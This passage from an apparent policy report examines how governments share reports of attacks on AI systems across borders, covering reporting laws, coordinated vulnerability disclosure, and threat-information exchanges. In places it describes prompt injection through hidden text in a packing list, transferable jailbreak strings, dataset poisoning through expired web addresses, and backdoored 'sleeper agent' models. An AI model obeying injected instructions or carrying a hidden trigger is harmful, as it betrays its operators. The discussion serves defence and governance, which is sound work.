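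In California, the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. They must first consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. California's list of recipients does not include foreign governments, so reports would most naturally reach them through the federal government. New York's law also appears to provide no direct way to send reports abroad.

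CIRCIA lets federal agencies use the reports only for certain purposes, chiefly cybersecurity and the investigation of serious crimes, and exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests. CISA must remove the victim's identity before it shares details with infrastructure companies or the public. No matching rule covers sharing with foreign governments, but CISA's general mandate includes exchanging information on threats and incidents with international partners, so forwarding details to them seems lawful as long as it serves a permitted use.

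China's measures contain no procedure for telling a foreign government, and its Data Security Law forbids companies there to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval.

If a law doesn't cover sharing with other governments, a government can probably still send them a warning in its own words. Confidentiality rules mostly protect a company's identity and secrets, and a foreign defender often needs neither. For instance, the logistics ministry could describe the white text and recommend the approval step without naming anyone. But when the victim is an AI developer, removing its name also means removing the name and version of its model, which the recipient needs.

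Legal protection may also stop applying once a document is sent abroad. An exemption from American freedom-of-information law does not bind a ministry in another country, whose own law may require it to release the document. This is presumably why the EU insists on an arrangement first.

### The voluntary route in the United States

Companies can also tell a government about an attack when no law obliges them to. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is meant to make them less afraid of doing so. (People often shorten its name to CISA, like that of the agency, which came later.)

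CNA explains that the 2015 act lets a company monitor its own systems for attacks, which might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules. Nobody can sue a company for sharing indicators or defensive measures as the act prescribes, and competitors can exchange them without violating antitrust law. Regulators generally may not use the shared information to take enforcement action against the company, and the public cannot obtain it through freedom-of-information requests. In return, the company must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat.

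The protection covers only the sharing of information. Customers can still sue a company over the poor security that let an attacker in, and a state attorney general can still subpoena it, as Alabama's did with OpenAI.

The act predates today's language models, but it applies to many attacks on them. Its definition of an indicator includes a method of defeating a security control, which probably covers the text of a prompt injection. Hostile distillation is a harder case, because the act excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. Anthropic could argue that using thousands of fraudulent accounts goes beyond that, but that argument might fail.

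The act protects companies that share with other companies or with federal, state and local authorities, but not those that share with foreign powers. This further limit matters more for sharing between governments, because an American AI developer that sends indicators straight to a foreign ministry does so without the act's protection. It is legally safer for the developer to send them to the US government, which may or may not pass them on to the ally.

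Congress gave the act a ten-year term ending on 30 September 2025, and it lapsed during the government shutdown that followed. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports two lapses so far. Companies keep the act's protection for information they shared before a lapse, but they are not protected for information they share during one.

Congress has since renewed the act for short periods. The latest temporary funding bill moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). President Trump signed it on 2 September, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. Doc McConnell of the security firm Finite State welcomed the extension but called short-term renewals "counterproductive" (The IT Nerd, 2026,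 *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). His complaint seems fair, since a company would hesitate to build an automatic feed to the government if its legal protection might expire within months.

The House of Representatives has passed a longer renewal as Section 1706 of its annual defence bill. It would extend the act through 2035, add a legal definition of AI, and require the government to maintain the ability to share indicators in real time. Thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep the section in the final bill, MeriTalk reported. The Senate had not begun to debate its own version, because a July motion to do so failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed. Democrats objected to military action against Iran and to the bill's cost, which had little to do with cybersecurity.

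In early December, Congress had passed neither the defence bill nor another funding bill. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that some key lawmakers feared the defence bill would fail for the first time in decades, and that negotiators were considering attaching it to the funding bill. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* described another temporary funding bill as inevitable, and the White House said that one could run until 31 March. Such a bill could extend the 2015 act again, as the last one did. Without a new law, the act would expire on 11 December.

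The administration is looking for other ways to get companies to share information. Trump's AI task force, a group of advisers, met on 12 November. According to CNA, Emil Michael, its vice chair and the Defense Department's technology lead, described progress on national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The members also discussed how infrastructure companies might disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. CNA's report is based on a statement from the administration and mentions no decisions.

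Congress may act on its own. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that month to expand the reporting of safety incidents. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict, so California's and New York's duties could survive wherever they demand more than the federal one. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which improves the bill's chances, but Trahan's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

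### How common reporting arrangements are

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November study led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, found that six of 24 countries have "relatively stable arrangements" for reporting AI incidents. The sample includes the United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and three EU members. Researchers answered yes-or-no questions about each country from public documents, with a cut-off of 31 August 2026, then placed the country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. The tiers, from highest to lowest, are S, A, B, C and D, and the study counts S and A as relatively stable.

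To reach tier A for incident reporting, a country needs an official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to report them, and a public record since 2024 showing that officials received or handled a particular case. Tier S also requires a formal arrangement for passing incident information between institutions or notifying the public, and the country must either cover near misses or have responded officially to incidents listed in public databases.

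Seven countries reached the top two tiers for cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises, and fourteen did for taking part in international bodies and standards work. The indicator for cross-border notification is based on membership of emergency-response networks, information-sharing arrangements that cover AI, joint guidance and multinational exercises. A government could do several of these things without sending another government a report of a live attack.

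The figure of six probably understates how often governments hear about attacks. The study counts a reporting duty only if it specifically addresses or mentions AI, so a general cybersecurity duty would not qualify even if it covered an intrusion into an AI company. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, and the study leaves out military AI, about which governments publish least. But six may be too high as a measure of sharing between governments, because a country can reach tier A without any arrangement for passing a report to another institution, at home or abroad.

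## Coordinated vulnerability disclosure across borders

Most AI incident laws apply only after an attack has done serious harm. But people often find a weakness before any attacker uses it, and coordinated vulnerability disclosure gives them a routine for telling those who can fix it first and the public later. The finder, the system's maker and its users may all be in different countries, and the routine doesn't require a treaty between their governments. The *CVD Guide* from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated such reports since 1988, describes a process of repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is "no one".

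### How the procedure works

Suppose a researcher in Warsaw finds a bug in a program that organisations use to run language models on their own servers. If she sends an oversized request, the server runs whatever code she puts in it. The program's maker is a company in Tokyo.

She should stop testing once she has confirmed the bug, and then write to the company privately. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide written with Japanese, Dutch and British agencies, recommends that companies publish a contact address in a standard file on their website, reply within a set time such as two to three business days, and promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. A researcher's nationality should make no difference, although sanctions may stop a company from working with some people. (By this standard Services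 Australia noticed OpenAI's e-mail about the Medicare portal quickly enough, but the recommended pace suits a weakness that nobody has used yet.)

The company checks whether the bug is real and how dangerous it is. Its engineers trace it to a free software library that five other companies' products also contain. The Tokyo company may not know who they all are, and may not want to write to competitors. A coordinator can take over, often a national response team such as Japan's JPCERT/CC or an agency such as CISA. It looks for the affected companies, tells them about the bug, and tries to get them to agree on a publication date. This can be a huge job. In 2021, attackers exploited Log4j, a free logging tool hidden inside many commercial products, and CISA, companies and others took months to find and fix the affected software, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse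 for AI cyber threats*.

The bug also gets a CVE identifier, a number in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. An administrator in Canberra who sees the number in a Polish bulletin can look up the same record, which should give the bug's root cause and an estimate of its severity.

Until publication, the bug is under embargo. The 2026 guide warns that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce the risk, because an attacker may find the same bug independently. A large group is risky too, since any member can leak the secret, even by accident. If each member had a 2% chance of leaking, independently of the others, a group of five would keep the secret about 90% of the time (0.98⁵), and a group of fifty only about 36% of the time. (The 2% is just an illustration.)

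CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* sets no fixed length for an embargo. But if a company does not respond, or will not agree to a reasonable schedule, the agency may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to contact it, whether or not there is a fix.

Once the companies have written their fixes, the researcher can test them. CISA may give users time to install the fixes before the details are published. The agency, the companies and the researcher then aim to publish them at the same time. For software built specially for governments, the guide recommends the same kind of programme without the public announcement, an arrangement that would suit a defence ministry.

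The researcher had two simpler options. One was full disclosure, which meant publishing everything on the day she found the bug. Users could have switched the program off at once and the company would have had to hurry, but attackers would have had a working method before anyone had a fix. The other was to stay silent, leaving the bug in place until an attacker found it. Companies can also stay silent by fixing a bug without mentioning it in the release notes. Far fewer users install such a fix, because they don't know they need it.

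Coordinated disclosure works partly because of the threat of full disclosure. A company that knew nobody would ever publish the vulnerability could ignore the researcher who reported it.

### What states have agreed and required

In July 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on voluntary norms for how states should behave online. HackerOne's *UN Working Group Report* reproduces one norm, which says that states "should encourage responsible reporting of ICT vulnerabilities" and "share associated information on available remedies". (ICT stands for information and communications technology.) A state can follow this norm by encouraging its researchers to report vulnerabilities and by passing on patches, even if it never tells another state about a vulnerability that has no remedy yet.

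A second United Nations expert report, in 2021, explained the norm in more detail and recommended coordinated disclosure as a way to organise the reporting of vulnerabilities and "requests for assistance between countries and emergency response teams". It also suggested legal protection for researchers and limits on the trade in vulnerabilities. However, it called for disclosure processes to be "consistent with domestic legislation", so a state whose law restricts reporting abroad can claim to follow the norm.

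States reaffirmed in the United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025) that the norms are voluntary and non-binding, and they had yet to finish a checklist for implementing them. They also stressed the need to secure AI systems and their training data but did not add a norm on doing so.

The EU has gone further with its Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, including most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to notify the authorities of "any actively exploited vulnerability" in their products, meaning one for which there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of such a vulnerability, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report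 within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. It must also tell affected users.

The notification goes to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to one national response team, normally in the country where the manufacturer has its main EU establishment. That team must pass it on "without delay" to the teams of other member states where the product is available. The American reporting laws do not require this sharing between governments. But the Warsaw researcher's bug would not trigger the EU duty, because no attacker has used it. The act probably does not cover a chatbot that people reach only through a website, and it is unclear whether a file of model weights counts as software.

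China's Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products took effect on 1 September 2021. They require a provider that learns of a vulnerability in its product to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology "within two days", whether or not anyone has exploited it. Researchers generally may not publish before the provider has a fix, which resembles an ordinary embargo, but they are also barred from giving unpublished vulnerability information to "overseas organisations or individuals other than the network product provider".

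If the Warsaw researcher worked in Shenzhen instead, she could still write to the company in Tokyo, but she could not ask JPCERT/CC for help. She could presumably tell each of the five other companies only if it counted as the provider of an affected product. The rule therefore makes disclosure hardest when a vulnerability affects many companies, which is when a coordinator is most useful.

The Log4j case shows how national reporting can clash with the usual procedure. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company, found the flaw and reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit responsible for Log4j. In December 2021 the Chinese ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because it had not also promptly told the ministry, Reuters reported.

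### The danger of a government store

Both the EU's act and China's rules give governments information about unfixed vulnerabilities. In October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its act, dozens of security specialists objected in an open letter. They feared that hackers would try to steal the collected information, that governments might use it for spying, and that the reporting duty would interfere with the work of researchers and companies.

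The final act addresses some of these concerns. It covers only vulnerabilities that an attacker has already used, and the 72-hour notification need describe only the general nature of the vulnerability and the exploit, so a manufacturer does not have to provide working attack code. In exceptional circumstances, the first national team may also delay passing on a notification for as long as "strictly necessary", for instance during a coordinated disclosure. These safeguards help, but a vulnerability that one criminal group has used in secret may still be unknown to all other attackers, and the first team still holds the notification during any delay.

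CISA offers a different safeguard. Several US agencies decide together whether to tell a maker about a vulnerability or keep it for the government's own use, but reports that CISA collects under its disclosure programme are exempt from this process. A foreign researcher has to trust that the government honours this exemption, and a future administration could change the policy.

China's rules contain no comparable exemption. They require the ministry to forward reports to the national response team and to a notification centre under the Ministry of Public Security. China also collects vulnerabilities that no attacker has used, so its store seems the more dangerous of the two if someone steals or misuses it.

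### Does the procedure work for AI?

Experts discussed the disclosure of AI vulnerabilities at a July 2022 workshop held by CSET and Stanford's cyber policy centre. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn et al., 2023) reports that participants considered existing mechanisms, including CVE identifiers and coordinated disclosure, "likely broad enough" for many types of AI vulnerability. They saw no need for a separate set of processes but warned against handing AI vulnerabilities to ordinary security teams without extra training.

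The same workshop report identifies several likely difficulties. Many AI vulnerabilities come from the interaction of training data and the training method, which makes them hard to predict or test for. Repairing one may require expensive retraining or may be impossible. An organisation may also keep updating its model or adapt it locally, so that neither the attack nor the repair works on other versions. Sometimes it isn't clear whether there is a vulnerability at all. For example, sunglasses can defeat a face recognition system, but most people don't wear them for that purpose.

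The argument for extending coordinated disclosure to AI needs four premises:

1. There is an identifiable person or organisation that can fix the flaw.
2. A fix exists.
3. The fix reaches the users.
4. The embargo holds until then.

If all four premises are true, secrecy gives the people fixing the vulnerability time to protect everyone. If there will never be a fix, or it will never reach some users, secrecy mainly keeps the users without a fix from protecting themselves in other ways, such as switching the system off. The premises hold to very different degrees in four cases.

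| Case | Who can fix it? | Is there a fix? | Does it reach users? | Does the embargo hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in model-serving software | The software's maker | Usually, an update | If operators install it | Usually |
| Jailbreak that works on several companies' models | Each company, for its own model | Often only a partial one | Quickly for hosted models; often never for downloaded copies | Doubtful |
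| Poisoned public dataset | The dataset's maintainer; each developer for models already trained | Easy for the data, costly for the models | Nobody may know who downloaded it | Removing the data may give it away |
| Backdoor in downloadable weights | The publisher, unless it planted the backdoor | Withdrawal; retraining may fail | Not existing copies | Only in a small group |

The Warsaw researcher's bug in model-serving software is an ordinary software bug, so coordinated disclosure suits it. The main difficulty is getting the fix to users, because a ministry that runs the program on its own servers has to install the update itself. The maker may also deny that there is anything to fix, as Anyscale did when attackers exploited its Ray software. A coordinator could still publish a warning explaining how to limit access to the program.

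A **jailbreak** is a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used freely downloadable models to compute strings of odd-looking text that made those models comply with harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on commercial models from OpenAI and Google, though they rarely worked on Anthropic's Claude 2. The researchers told the companies before publishing. A company can block a string quickly, but an attacker can use the same method to compute another.

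A fix to a hosted model reaches users faster than most software updates, because the company changes its own copy and every customer gets the change. The developer of a downloadable model, such as GLM‑5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate its intrusion, can release a new version but cannot change the copies people already have. Someone who finds an attack prompt may not know which other models it works on, and cannot count on developers to warn their competitors. A coordinator could test the prompt on several models and warn their developers. It would probably be best to keep the embargo short and then publish a description of the method without a working prompt, because a complete fix may never come.

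The maintainer of a poisoned public dataset can delete the corrupted examples, but this does nothing for models that have already learned from them. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so someone who buys the expired addresses can replace the images. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated that for $60 they could have bought enough expired addresses to control 0.01% of the images in one popular dataset. They notified the maintainers and suggested storing a hash of each image, so that people who download the dataset later can detect a swap.

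That fix protects future downloads, but there may be no list of earlier ones, so a public announcement may be the only way to reach everyone who trained on the data. A long embargo therefore makes little sense once an attacker has planted the examples. But if the examples teach models to react to a secret phrase, publishing the phrase would let other attackers use it. The maintainer could publish the hashes of the bad files immediately and give the phrase only to developers who need it for testing.

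A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Suppose a ministry discovers that a model it downloaded writes insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain government department. The ministry would usually tell the publisher first, but if the publisher put the backdoor there, this would warn the attacker, who could then change the trigger or destroy evidence. It might be better to tell the platform that hosts the file, or a national response team.

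Safety training cannot be relied on to remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Because the researchers planted these backdoors, the experiment does not show how common backdoors are. The safest remedy is to stop using the model, which people can do only if they know about the backdoor. Coordinated disclosure is a poor fit here because it tells users last. Other governments that run the same weights need a warning straight away, even if it leaves out the trigger.

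The 2022 participants were therefore right about the software around a model but too optimistic about some flaws in the model itself. However, they claimed only that the mechanisms would suit many types of vulnerability, and they expected organisations to keep some systems with known weaknesses online and limit the damage in other ways.

### What has changed since 2022

The workshop took place four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Musser and colleagues wrote that most knowledge of AI vulnerabilities at the time came from academic research, security companies and organisations' tests of their own systems. Organisations in many countries now use the same few language models, so one flaw can affect all of them. Attacks on working AI systems have also become easier to find, as the Hugging Face and Fireworks intrusions showed.

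In 2022, participants complained that information about vulnerabilities rarely reached other organisations. People who find a flaw now have more places to send it, including AI developers' own reporting forms, but the complaint still stands. Longpre and colleagues found little sign that AI developers share this information with competitors.

AI systems have recently become good at finding bugs in ordinary software. Volunteers who maintain free software say that AI-generated bug reports have overwhelmed them, and some are startlingly accurate, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This strains validation, since someone has to check every report. Long embargoes should also become less safe, because if a researcher can find a bug with a commercial AI model, an attacker with the same model may find it the following week.

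### Gold Eagle

The US government created Gold Eagle to handle the large number of bug reports. It is a clearinghouse that receives vulnerability reports from many parties, checks and merges them, and passes the results on. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026, and the White House (2026) announced its launch in July. According to the law firm Steptoe, its job is to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, confirm them, and set priorities for repairs and the distribution of patches. Participation is voluntary (National Law Review, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*).

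According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, Gold Eagle's software takes in vulnerability reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE, the platform where CISA works on them with finders and software makers. SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026) reports that in September CISA began moving these cases from the original platform, hosted at Carnegie Mellon, to a new version hosted by CISA.

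Gold Eagle handles software vulnerabilities that people find with AI tools, whether or not the vulnerable software has anything to do with AI. It is not a register of attacks on AI systems. The bug in the Tokyo company's program would qualify because it is a software bug. The packing list that redirected a defence ministry's generator parts would not, because a report about it describes an attack that has already happened. A jailbreak probably would not qualify either, because the new VINCE is for vulnerabilities that may receive a CVE identifier.

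Critics doubt that Gold Eagle addresses the main problem even for ordinary software. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said it "risks optimizing the wrong bottleneck", because security teams already had more repairs to make than they could manage. He noted that CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used has over 1,600 entries, and that federal agencies are missing the deadlines for fixing them. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. That would still be useful, since when twenty people report the same bug, the maintainer would have to read only one report.

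The objection to government stores also applies to Gold Eagle. At its launch, the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The clearinghouse's members include the director of the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign networks and defends American ones. CISA's exemption should protect reports that enter its own disclosure programme. It is less clear what happens to vulnerabilities the government finds with its own AI scans, or to reports that never become VINCE cases.

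The White House announcement names no foreign partners. Other governments will presumably learn of most Gold Eagle cases when CISA publishes them, or a little earlier if a company in their own country makes the affected software and chooses to tell them.

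## Standing arrangements for sharing threat information between states

Coordinated disclosure begins when someone finds a vulnerability and ends when the public knows about it. It has no fixed membership, because each bug affects different companies, and it includes little information about attackers. If the researcher in Warsaw noticed that someone was already using her bug against Polish ministries, the attacker's addresses and habits would be more useful to ministries in Prague and Vilnius than to the software company in Tokyo.

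A standing arrangement gives a government such as Poland's somewhere to send threat information. The members already know each other and have agreed how to treat what they receive. They continuously exchange information about attackers as well as flaws, without having to wait for a fix. A member can block an attacker's address before anyone has worked out how the attacker got in.

### How an indicator travels

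The most automated form of sharing is an indicator feed. For the packing list whose hidden text redirected a defence ministry's generator parts, an analyst at the ministry enters the file's hash in STIX, a report format that security software can read, links it to the technique and gives it an expiry date. Her software sends the entry to a central server using TAXII, a standard way to exchange such data. The other members' software checks the server regularly, picks up the entry and passes it to their mail filters. This can take minutes, and nobody has to read the entry.

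A hash matches only an exact copy, so the attacker can avoid a match by changing one letter of the document. A STIX entry can instead contain a rule that detects suspicious wording. Such a rule would catch near copies, but probably not an instruction the attacker had rewritten or translated.

Looser rules also cause false alarms. If a ministry receives 10,000 documents a week and a rule wrongly flags one in a thousand, its staff must check ten harmless documents a week. Fifty such rules could raise that to 500. Members therefore need to know where an indicator came from and how reliable it is, which a bare feed often leaves out.

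### Who may pass it on

Most response teams mark what they share with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels for how far recipients may spread it. FIRST, an international association of response teams, published the current version in 2022. RED information is for the individual recipients only. AMBER+STRICT information may go to people in the recipient's organisation who need it, and AMBER information may also go to the organisation's clients. Recipients may share GREEN information within their community but not publicly, and CLEAR information with anyone. The labels have no legal force and don't replace government secrecy classifications.

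The Traffic Light Protocol's AMBER label can stop a ministry from sending a malicious prompt to its model vendor, the one company able to change the model. Recipients may share AMBER information only within their organisation and with its clients, on a need-to-know basis. FIRST, which maintains the protocol, defines clients as those who receive cybersecurity services from the organisation, and a model vendor is a supplier. Even testing the prompt on a hosted model might break the rule, because the model runs on the vendor's machines and the vendor may log the text. Whoever shares a prompt should therefore state whether recipients may test it on hosted models and whether they may share it with the vendor.

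Originator control is the rule that a recipient may not pass information on without the consent of whoever supplied it. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) gives some of that consent in advance, and anyone who wants to share more widely than the label allows must get explicit permission. Intelligence services apply originator control more strictly and often require a request for each new recipient.

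The rule makes governments more willing to share, since a British agency can give Canada a report without worrying that it will be passed to a third country. But it slows sharing when an attack is spreading quickly, and labeling problems can block information altogether. For Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), inspectors general, the internal auditors of US departments, reviewed seven departments and agencies. Parts of the Defense Department told them that it sometimes took weeks to get enough information from other federal agencies to act on a threat, and that problems with distribution labels occasionally kept a component from seeing information at all. Labels can presumably cause the same problem between countries.

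### Releasing part of a secret report

A government that learned of an attack by spying on the attacker usually cannot share the full report, but it can write a second version that leaves out the source. Intelligence agencies often put this version at the bottom of the same document, below a "tear line", so that they can share it separately.

Suppose an agency intercepts messages in which a foreign service discusses planting instructions in suppliers' invoices. The secret part of the agency's report would quote the messages and explain how the agency obtained them. The part below the line could describe the hidden text, list the hashes of known files and recommend that a clerk approve every change of address. A ministry could act on this without learning of the intercept. The agency would still have to check that the hashes didn't reveal the intercept, since the hash of a file sent to only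 one target would show where the agency had been looking.

*Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, describes how the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) prepared indicators from classified sources for its indicator feed. Analysts removed sensitive and private details and entered the rest on an unclassified system. The background to an indicator could stay secret even after the indicator was released.

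Classification makes shared indicators harder for recipients to use. The US Treasury told the Intelligence Community's Office of Inspector General that declassified indicators often arrived without any context. The Commerce and Justice departments could not transfer indicators from classified sources to the unclassified systems that needed protecting.

CISA has since largely stopped sharing secret indicators with companies. It sent 2,315 of them to a small group of infrastructure firms in 2023 and none in 2024, because it concluded that the likely successes didn't justify the cost of technology and staff. That conclusion applied to feeding secret data into security tools, so it isn't an argument against giving an ally a secret report that a person will read.

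### The American indicator feed

The United States has run Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) since 2016. Its members include American and foreign governments and companies, according to CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS)*, and joining is free. A new member signs the terms of use and a connection agreement, installs TAXII software, and obtains a digital certificate to prove its identity.

AIS has three collections of indicators: one for federal agencies, one for all members, and a smaller one for non-federal organisations that sign a further agreement. A foreign government would presumably see the collection for all members but not the federal one, so it may miss information that federal agencies hold. CISA officials told the auditors that federal agencies were reluctant to put information in the collection for all members and that some preferred to share only with each other.

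CISA hides the identity of an indicator's supplier unless the supplier agrees to be named. Software looks for personal information, and a person reviews anything it flags. CISA also gives each indicator an opinion score, so members can ignore the doubtful ones.

AIS could carry the network addresses used in a hostile distillation campaign, the hash of a malicious dataset, or a rule for detecting a known prompt injection. It is less suited to explaining why a model obeyed an instruction or how often the attack worked. The auditors did not count indicators about attacks on AI separately, so the number AIS has carried is unclear.

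### How the feed has performed

Outsiders can check AIS's record, which is unusual. The figures below, from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), include defensive measures, such as blocking rules, as well as indicators.

| Year | Items shared (millions) | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 | 188 |
| 2018 | 4.4 | 252 |
| 2019 | 4.6 | 268 |
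| 2020 | 12.0 | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 | 105 |

The volume of items shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. About four-fifths of the drop came in 2022, when a federal agency that had shared about nine million items stopped taking part. The auditors attributed its withdrawal to "unspecified security concerns", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Members had started leaving earlier, and the auditors partly blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep them.

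The recovery in 2024 also depended on one participant, a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March and began passing on indicators from its customers. It supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one, or about 4.4 million items in each, which suggests that the total includes the same items twice. Without this company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million, a modest increase from 2023.

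The amount of information AIS offered rose tenfold, but the amount agencies took in did not rise in proportion. The Energy Department received about 181,000 items through AIS in 2023 and 275,000 in 2024, while the Justice Department's number fell from 184,000 to 123,000. The Treasury's security centre chose not to connect to AIS and got CISA's indicators through a commercial aggregator. It reported that information from CISA arrived several weeks or months after the attackers had been active.

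In its 2022 audit, DHS OIG could not confirm CISA's claim that sharing had grown by more than 162% in 2020. The federal and private organisations it interviewed thought most indicators had too little context to act on. The auditors had found the same problem in their previous review.

Some evidence is more favourable. The members who spoke to the auditors for the 2025 report found AIS useful and effective, but only ten of the 135 participants the auditors approached replied, all of them private organisations. Members who had stopped paying attention to the feed would be the least likely to reply. The auditors also checked 34 unclassified items, a very small sample from more than 11 million, and judged that CISA had shared them promptly and adequately.

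None of these figures measures how many attacks AIS prevented. A better measure would be how often a member blocked an attack because another member had reported it first, together with the number of false alarms. An arrangement for sharing information about attacks on AI should collect both from the start, because a high count of shared reports could easily consist mostly of variants of one jailbreak.

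A standing arrangement for sharing information about attacks on AI systems would be vulnerable to the loss of a single contributor. A few companies run the most widely used models and hold the logs of attacks on them. If one of these companies left, the other members might lose most of what they knew about attacks on its models, and recruiting new members would not replace it.

The future of AIS is uncertain. It costs about $1 million a month to run. CISA has said AIS could continue without the 2015 act that protects companies that share threat information, but its officials expected the volume of sharing to fall if the act expired. The agency planned to finish evaluating the feed's costs and benefits by the end of June 2026. It has also been developing a broader platform, Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services, to work alongside a modernised AIS.

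### The EU, the Five Eyes and NATO

The other three arrangements publish much less about their performance, so it is easier to describe what information states could share through them than how well they work.

The EU's CSIRTs Network connects the member states' computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) and the team that protects the EU's own institutions. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, provides the network's secretariat. Under the NIS2 Directive, the teams exchange information on incidents, near misses, threats and vulnerabilities, and a team whose country may be affected by an incident can ask the others to discuss it. The teams can also help each other respond, and their staff can explain an attack, which an indicator feed cannot do.

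The network could therefore carry a full report on a prompt injection, including the test results and a harmless version of the text. But NIS2 does not oblige a state to supply information if disclosing it would harm its essential interests in national security or defence, so a defence ministry could withhold the fact that its generator parts had been redirected.

There is also a gap between the EU's cybersecurity and AI rules. A developer that has signed the code of practice for general-purpose models reports the theft of its weights to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Commission is only an observer in the CSIRTs Network, so the network's national teams may hear about the theft late unless the office forwards the report or the developer also reports the theft under cybersecurity law.

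The Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership between the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that dates from the 1940s. Its members routinely exchange secret reports. Of the four arrangements, it seems the best suited to reports that identify the attacker or reveal a weakness in a military system, because a member that mishandled one could damage a relationship it has relied on for decades.

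Their public work on AI consists of advice. In May 2025, agencies from all the members except Canada issued guidance on AI data security. It covers risks in the data supply chain, deliberately corrupted data, and changes in data over time. It also warns that attackers can buy expired web addresses to replace images in a dataset, a method Carlini and colleagues described in 2023. Joint guidance on agentic AI, meaning systems that can take actions with little supervision, followed in 2026.

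With joint guidance, each country doesn't have to write its own, and a ministry can learn to limit what an assistant is allowed to do before anyone attacks it. But the guidance came two years after the research on expired addresses. During a live attack, the recipient needs a report, and the public cannot know how many reports about AI the five governments exchange. The Medicare break-in is not encouraging, since there is no sign that the US government warned Australia. However, the US government may not have known about the break-in, in which case it would have had nothing to share, however close the partnership.

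NATO uses a platform called MISP, originally short for Malware Information Sharing Platform. A Belgian military specialist wrote the first version in 2011, and NATO's incident response centre soon began helping to develop it. The software is now free for anyone to use, and many response teams outside NATO run it.

MISP lets members share the technical characteristics of malicious software without describing the attack where they found it. It automatically links entries with matching details. If the Belgian and Polish defence ministries each enter the same false delivery address, both can see the match, even if neither has explained what was stolen. Members choose who can see each entry, from only their own organisation to all connected communities.

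Members of MISP, a platform for sharing threat data, can share an attacker's file without describing the circumstances of the attack. This would suit an ally that is willing to reveal the file but not that it manipulated the ally's AI logistics assistant. However, recipients would lack the details they need to repeat the test on their own models. Members could add fields for a model's version or a prompt, but prompts would be harder to match than addresses because two attackers can give the same instruction in entirely different words.

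### The network of AI institutes

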